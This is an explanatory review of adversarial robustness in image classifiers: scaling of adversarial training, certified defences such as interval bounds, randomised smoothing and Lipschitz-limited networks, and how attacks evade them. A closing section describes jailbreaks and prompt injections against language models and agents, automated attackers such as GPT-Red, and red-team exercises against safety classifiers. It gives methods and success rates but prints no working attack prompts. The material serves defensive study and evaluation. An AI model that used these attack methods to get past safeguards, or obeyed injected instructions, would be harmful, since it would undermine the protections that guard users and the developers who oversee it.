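It also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images that match real ones perfectly. With the generators available in 2024, the predicted ceiling is lower. Reaching human performance, which the paper also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The paper's best network took a little more than 10^21 operations.

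The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks of current size. By the paper's rule for estimating computation, the largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, around 1,000 times as many as the smallest. The estimate of 10^30 is 4 billion times larger than that, so a small error in α, β or E would make an enormous difference. The formula also describes only one type of network and one training method. Wu and colleagues' transformer did slightly better than the best WideResNet with a similar number of training examples, so better architectures can still improve on the formula's curve.

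These results support the practical reading if the target is 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, because even adversarial training at an impractical scale would barely reach it. They provide little evidence about a target of 70%, because training on fresh examples already reaches it and the scaling experiments didn't test whether training on a large stored set could do the same.

Training on more ordinary images, without adversarial training, improves robustness much less. CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images, has the same geometric weakness that Salvatore and colleagues found in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The set of small images that it confidently matches to "a photo of a cat" varies along about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. For full-size images, the set that it matches to a meaningless string of letters has about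 as many dimensions as the set for a real description.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the average success rate of attacks by 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. The attacks were random noise, masks, inserted or altered objects, image corruptions and changes of style. None used a network's gradients to search for the worst change within an ε-ball, so the study doesn't confirm or revise Bartoldson and colleagues' ceiling.

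### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A robust accuracy of 100% may be impossible for any kind of classifier. If changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255 can turn a small picture of a horse into something people would call a different animal, a classifier that still answers "horse" is wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions.

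People correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images, and their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of its four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. The others showed no clear object. Invalid images don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, and leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

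So the benchmark exaggerates how far networks are from human performance, but a gap of 17 points remains after the correction. The correction is rough, because there were few labellers and they knew the purpose of the study. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes. AutoAttack's changes were designed to fool the network, and an attacker trying to fool people could presumably lower human accuracy further.

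Human accuracy closely matches the scaling law's ceiling, which suggests that invalid images cause the ceiling but doesn't prove it. Human accuracy here depends on which network the researchers attacked. A more robust network would leave fewer misclassified images for people to label, but attacks strong enough to fool it might change the images more visibly.

### Images far from the training data

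RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a high score doesn't show how well a network would withstand attacks on images unlike those it was trained on.

*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* tests images that are unlike anything in the training set. It multiplies every pixel value by one constant and adds another, which changes an image's contrast and brightness, and then attacks the result. With constants of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, black changes from 0 to 0.1 and white from 1 to 0.9, and a handwritten digit is still easy to read. The attacks had high success rates on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

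Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, whose filters ignore sufficiently dark pixels, suggests one way this could happen. If the background is already at 0.1 instead of 0, an attacker needs a smaller change to make it bright enough to affect the filters. The network learned a rule that suits digits on a black background, and training on more adversarial examples of the same digits would not require a different rule.

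Blind spots are hard to remove by adding data, because someone has to decide which unfamiliar images to add. Generated images don't obviously help, since generators are built to reproduce the existing dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues measure image quality by how closely the generated images match that dataset.

Even without an attacker, a change in conditions can affect adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the software guide reports a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarially trained networks, though, and one of them, a WRN-70-16, averaged 82.8% accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network.

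### Attacks of a different kind

An ε-ball in one norm leaves out many small changes that another norm allows. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the trade-offs in defending one network against several kinds of change. For CIFAR-10, they combined ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 with ℓ1 changes whose absolute values sum to at most 2,000/255, or about 7.84, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

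Under the ℓ1 limit, an attacker can switch seven colour values from 0 to 1, changing each by 64 times as much as the ℓ∞ limit allows. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values slightly, for a total change of about 48, six times the ℓ1 limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so training on examples from one doesn't cover the other, however many examples are used.

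A network withstands both kinds of attack on an image only if neither fools it, so its combined robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under the more damaging attack. It will be lower if the other attack fools the network on any other images. Testing is also more demanding because both kinds of attack have to be strong. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so their reported accuracies might fall under a more thorough test.

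RobustBench has separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so it doesn't measure combined robustness. A network that ranks highly on one may not do well on the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes also testing networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, on the grounds that a score for a single norm can hide much worse failures.

Training against a wider range of attacks can extend protection, but only as far as the training generalises. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks cope with changes to the structure of images but not with changes to their colours. Researchers can add colour changes to the threat model once they know about them, but their list of attack types is still incomplete, as the list of individual perturbations was in the 2017 experiment.

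## Defences that prove or enforce robustness without listing attacks

Adversarial training checks only the points that its attack reaches. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what this can miss. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make a small network misread a handwritten "eight" with changes of up to 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network read it as a "two".

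Exhaustive searches take far too long for most networks, so certified defences calculate a bound that holds for every point in the ε-ball. The bound may be too pessimistic to certify a safe input, but a correct bound never certifies an input if an attacker can get a different answer by changing it within the ε-ball.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range for each unit wide enough to contain every value the unit could have.

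Suppose a network has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. One hidden unit adds the inputs and another subtracts the second input from the first. Both are ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero. The score is the first unit's output minus the second unit's output minus 0.3, and the classification is correct if the score is positive.

1. The inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.3 and 0.5.
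2. Their sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and their difference between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1.

This bound is positive, so no permitted change can alter the answer. The true minimum is 0.3, which is higher than the bound because the bound combines the smallest sum, which occurs when the first input is 0.4, with the largest difference, which occurs when that input is 0.6. The input can't have both values at once. If the network subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.3, the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, although the true minimum would still be 0.1. Such gaps accumulate over many layers, and for an ordinary deep network the final range is usually too wide to prove anything.

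For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the method tracks the centre m and half-width r of each range:

m → Wm + b and r → |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This applies the exact formula for linear classifiers one layer at a time. It costs about as much as running the network twice, yet it covers all 10^3780 digital images in the usual ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph.

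Gowal and colleagues made the bounds useful by training on them. They calculate the loss as if the correct label got its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. They raise ε slowly from zero during training and keep the ordinary loss as part of the objective. The network adapts until the ranges become tight. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a much slower solver raised this only to 32.0%. Training was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds per pass through the data on a small digit network, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

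On MNIST, they certified 92.0% of test images against changes of up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest reported PGD attack at that limit, so on this easy dataset the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the accuracy adversarial training had achieved under attack.

CIFAR-10 has been much harder. Newer methods train on a mixture of the PGD loss and the interval loss, since the true worst-case loss lies between the two. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also trains the network's internal features to resemble those of an adversarially trained network. This raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 50.0% in 2018 to 64.4%. At 8/255 it reached 35.1%, only three points more than in 2018, with 55.2% accuracy on clean images.

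Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise found only marginal progress at larger perturbation sizes since interval training began. They also point out that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, every method they retested gave a worse combination of clean and certified accuracy, so published scores are probably somewhat too high.

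### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds require access to every layer. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

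R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and p₂ is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

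The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, or 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. Moving the image that far ties the vote. No network with the same vote shares can lose its majority at a shorter distance, so the guarantee is tight.

The method has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that the label's true share is above 93.3%. With σ = 0.5 and all the remaining votes assigned to a single rival, the certified radius is 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to 1.9, but classifying one image then requires running the network 100,000 times. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*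 (2026) is designed to make certification fast enough for small devices, though some of its tests still use 100,000 samples.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the image harder to recognise. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 is half the full range. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked on that dataset.

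### Lipschitz-limited networks

Smoothing limits how fast a network's answer can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network. Lipschitz-limited networks have such a limit built into their layers, so a single ordinary run gives a certificate that doesn't depend on sampling.

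The certified ℓ2 radius is

(top score − runner-up's score) / (√2 × L),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 arises because a change of length 1 in that list closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score by 0.71 and raising the runner-up by 0.71. With L = 1, a lead of 0.34 therefore gives a radius of 0.24.

A large lead of the top class's score over the runner-up guarantees little if the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown or very large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to erase it. A Lipschitz-limited network is certified to keep its classification for any change up to a distance of 0.24.

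A layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no layer can stretch distances, the constants multiply to at most 1, compared with nearly 800,000 for the AlexNet that Szegedy and colleagues examined. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. Some add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, some calculate orthogonal weights from unrestricted ones, and others change the training step so that the weights stay orthogonal. The loss also has to encourage large leads for the correct class, because a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have its decision boundary right next to the images.

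The main drawback of preventing a network from amplifying small differences is that it also becomes less able to use small differences that matter. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so designers of such networks have to replace or modify them. Lipschitz-constrained networks also need a lot of data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

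*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion weights. It keeps the matrices orthogonal during training and replaces convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions, which don't change the length of any vector.

### Certified scores and scores under attack

The table shows leading certified results from 2026. The interval results come from De Palma and the Lipschitz results from Hu and colleagues, who trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii.

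| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Interval bounds and PGD | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Interval bounds and PGD | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz-limited | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Lipschitz-limited | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Interval bounds and PGD | 28.6% | 14.1% |
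| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz-limited | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Lipschitz-limited | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, several interval-based methods certify about 35% of test images, but De Palma notes that Lipschitz-limited networks do better. On ImageNet, smoothing certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, while Lipschitz-limited networks certify 41.2% at a smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14. However, the Lipschitz-limited networks' certificates are quick to compute and require no sampling.

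These results count against the strict reading for most test images. Hu and colleagues trained their network on a finite set, yet it provably has no adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 0.14 of around 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. The strict reading could still be true of the other images, or of larger changes.

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is much smaller than the usual benchmark limit. It lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each. RobustBench lets the attacker change all 3,072 by up to 8 steps each. The 81.7% therefore doesn't mean this network is more robust than the leaderboard's best, which is 73.7% accurate under attack.

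Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack aren't directly comparable, even with the same norm and limit, because the first is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound. De Palma shows how far apart they can be by comparing two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image couldn't certify any of the first 500 test images. The network trained for certification kept 36.8% under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8% of the same 500 images. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it with current tools.

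The gap between 35.1% certified accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack has several causes. Part of it is robustness that nobody can prove, and part is accuracy lost in making proofs possible. De Palma's certified network is also much smaller than the other one and was trained without generated images.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one input. Anyone using a Lipschitz-limited network can compute a new certificate for each new image, but the share of images certified in a test set may not carry over to future images, as Bastounis and colleagues proved for some data distributions.

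A robustness certificate applies to only one threat model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. The certificates were correct, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move an image an ℓ2 distance of about 12 times the certified radius.

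A certificate guarantees that a network will give the same answer for all images near a given one, even if that answer is wrong. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image so that a user who sees only the altered version receives a wrong answer with a valid certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of such an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the ball around the altered image that the classifier certifies for the wrong label.

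The software that computes certificates can contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference code for GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz-limited networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common error is to stop too early when running an algorithm that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, which makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

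### Curvature regularisation

Some of the researchers who reported the failed retraining experiment soon proposed a defence that needs no stored perturbations. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes a network's loss much less curved around each image, so that the loss changes almost linearly as the image changes. They then asked whether reducing the curvature directly would also make a network robust.

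Curvature matters because an attacker benefits from a slope that gets steeper along the way. Suppose the loss has to rise by c to cause an error, its gradient at the image has length g, and its greatest curvature is ν. If a quadratic curve describes the loss well near the image, the smallest successful change has an ℓ2 length of at least

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = 1 and c = 1, this is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.25 at ν = 24.

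Measuring curvature in all 3,072 directions would be slow, so the method checks only one. It computes the gradient at the image x, takes a short step h in the direction z given by the signs of that gradient, and computes the gradient again. Training then minimises

loss + γ × ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the slope stays the same. The gradient is a sensible direction to check because it tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature.

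Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger WideResNet, the figures were 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. The penalty needs two gradient calculations per image, while strong adversarial training needs around ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. A 100-step attack lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%, so the robustness seems genuine.

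These results come without a proof. The formula assumes that the loss is quadratic, and the penalty covers one direction around each training image. A stronger attack could therefore find more errors, and all these tests predate AutoAttack. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates curvature limits that hold everywhere, which give certified radii.

### Purification and abstention

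Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Akhtar and colleagues built a rectifier to do this for universal perturbations. Other defences are designed to detect altered inputs and refuse to classify them. According to Brau and colleagues, both kinds of defence have tended to work against known attacks but fail against stronger or better-tuned ones. An attacker who knows about the purifier or detector can search for changes that fool both it and the classifier.

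Abstention is more dependable when it is based on a certificate. GloRo adds an extra output meaning "no answer", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε. The network answers only if its top score is higher than this, which is exactly when it can certify the answer at radius ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.14, the extra output scores about 0.2 more than the runner-up. If the top score is 1.5, the network therefore answers when the runner-up scores 1.2 but abstains when it scores 1.35.

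A system that abstains when it cannot certify a result also rejects many harmless images. If the ImageNet network of Hu and colleagues returned a label only when it could certify the result at a radius of 36/255, it would reject images it classifies correctly, amounting to 15.8% of the test set. An attacker could also make it abstain on other images by pushing them close enough to the decision boundary.

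## What happens when deployed systems are patched against known attacks

Developers of language models look for attacks on products already in public use, train the model on those that succeed, release a new version and start again. Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker puts in the model's input to override the instructions it should follow. Direct injections appear in a user's own messages, and indirect ones appear in material the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page.

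### Text without an ε-ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel value in an image by 1 out of 255, but has to replace or add whole tokens in text. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the conversion of text into tokens isn't differentiable. An attacker therefore can't simply follow a gradient as PGD does.

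For language models, researchers need a limit other than the ε-ball. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a common one, which lets the attacker add a fixed number of tokens to the end of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even ten added tokens allow about 10^47 combinations. Real attackers aren't held to this limit and can rewrite a whole request, and there is no agreed measure of how large such a change is.

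The definition of an adversarial example also requires that the correct answer stay the same. Adding a faint pattern to an image of a cat rarely changes the correct label, but changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. Researchers therefore have to judge whether an attack succeeded from the meaning of each response, and they usually use another language model to do this. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that for some attacks, most of the successes its automatic judge counted may have been false positives. Judges can also miss real successes, so a published success rate may be too high or too low.

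### Generalising from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single observed attack. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations per strategy with different harmful goals. Their best defence was a separate language-model classifier that screens each prompt before the main model answers it. They fine-tuned this classifier on the imitations and harmless prompts.

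On average across three main models, this cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions of the strategies, which the classifier hadn't trained on, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly increased.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues repeated the original examples until the training set was equally large, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with all the imitations. A filter that searches prompts for text patterns typical of attacks also did well against the original strategies, but it lost much more of its effect when the strategies changed.

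So a stored set built from very few real attacks can generalise well. But this test was easier than the 2017 test, because Peng and colleagues apparently prepared the attacks in advance and didn't let an attacker search for weaknesses in the fine-tuned classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways around it.

### Attacks on a network's internal values

Searching for adversarial text during training takes a lot of computation. R2D2, an earlier method that does this, needs 2,570 passes through the network to compute one example. Xhonneux and colleagues instead alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Because embeddings vary continuously, a ten-step attack similar to PGD can search a small ball around each one. This makes the min-max objective practical again, and the whole training took about 300 times less computation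 than R2D2.

Training on altered embeddings made models more robust to attacks that use real prompts, even though the embeddings don't correspond to any actual text. One automated jailbreak attack succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against its counterpart trained on embeddings. Another model, Phi-3-mini, withstood all three of the main attacks. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate of these attacks on Phi-3-mini could still be as high as about 7%. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a third model in the same way but without the attacks, it became no more robust.

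The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, and harmful requests showed the same pattern. Computing more attacks on the same requests would probably not have fixed this. Similarly, image networks gain more from new photographs than from new attacks on old ones.

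Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to deeper layers, altering the network's internal values at four of them at once. Before any extra training, five kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 8.9% to 48.8% of the time. Refusal training alone lowered the range to 1.0% to 14.3%, and adding attacks on the embeddings and deeper layers to that training lowered it to 0% to 6.8%. The researchers still found working jailbreaks by hand.

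### How model size changes the balance

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came closest to the 2017 recipe in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They retrained language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In each round they computed 200 new attacked examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of the pool and clean data. Unlike the 2017 perturbations, each attack was made for one input, and old examples stayed in the pool.

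After five rounds, or 1,000 attacked examples, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, with no sign of the plateau that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found after one round.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. Before adversarial training, one model was easier to fool on the spam task than a model about 50 times smaller. Larger models learned more from each attacked example, so they needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, although each round took more computation. They also coped better when the attacker placed the added text slightly earlier in the prompt, but no model was reliably robust when the text came at the very beginning.

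Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the amount the attacker needed, but didn't double it. If, for example, the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, making attacks need ten times as much computation would take 100 times as much training. Increasing the model's size shifted this relationship in the defender's favour. If the trend continues, attacks on very large models will eventually need more computation than the defence, but the models in the study hadn't reached that point.

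Comparing totals also leaves out how often each side must do its work. The defender trains a model once, whereas the main attack in this study needs a new search for every input. An attacker who finds a method that works on many inputs avoids most of those searches.

### OpenAI's training against an automated attacker

Atlas is a web browser from OpenAI with an agent that can read pages and act on a user's behalf. Within days of its launch in October 2025, users were sharing prompt injections that worked on it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle for finding such attacks before outsiders do. A language model writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would react, and revises the injection. OpenAI trains this attacker by rewarding successful attacks, then trains the agent on attacks that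 currently work on it and releases the new version.

The December 2025 update followed the discovery of a new class of attacks. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it aims to keep making attacks harder to carry out.

In July 2026, *GPT-Red* described a stronger attacker that learned by competing against a varied group of defending models. In tests against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

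GPT-Red had finished its own training by then, so the 0.05% resembles an old attacker's win rate against a retrained KataGo. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do much better. OpenAI also reports that it kept finding new threats to existing models as it scaled up the training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and external content.

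OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether robustness extends to unfamiliar attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In another test, attackers unlike those used in training could adapt over several messages, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt within a set budget. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in that test too. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. These checks would reveal whether a model had lost its resistance to old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

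### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic built the training data. Claude helped generate many example prompts and answers from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic then translated some of these and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers therefore learned from descriptions of forbidden content as well as from past attacks.

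On 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight of its forbidden questions. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

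Further testing exposed weaknesses that arose partly because the system judged prompts and answers separately. Adding more attacks to the training data might not have helped, since an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's redesign, in which a classifier reads both sides of the conversation. This change cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. A first check that uses the model's internal activity and needs little computation reduced the final system's computing overhead to about 1%. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

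Testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence of progress over the first version, because even if testers could still find a universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public test, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic also runs a standing programme inviting outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems.

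### Old and new results side by side

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The figures for cyberattack requests come from OpenAI's account of Astra's development. The figures from Gray Swan, a security firm, are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
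|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one class of direct injections | GPT-5.1: up to 95% or more | GPT-5.6 Sol: under 10% |
| OpenAI, indirect injections | Before GPT-6 Astra: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injections, up to 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injections, up to 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

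GPT-5.6 Sol showed little improvement on Gray Swan's test, although OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks and measured large gains in its own tests. Some of its new robustness may apply only to those attacks. But a competitor published this comparison, and the companies may have tested the model with different settings and safeguards.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections against that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so some targets evidently resist even repeated attempts.

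The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it worked as a browser agent. If those scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will encounter, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that both models resisted fixed disguises almost completely, and that most of their remaining weaknesses were to adaptive attacks.

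### The limits of evidence from deployment

Such records can show how many attempts, how many hours or how much computation a successful attack takes, and how long a system lasts before someone breaks it. One confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a month without reported jailbreaks is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since attackers may have kept their successes secret or worked on another product.

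Developers also choose which results to publish. Some give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's December 2025 account gives none. OpenAI has since dropped two injection tests from its system cards because recent models pass them almost completely. That is reasonable, but it makes long-term comparison harder. The choice of test can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

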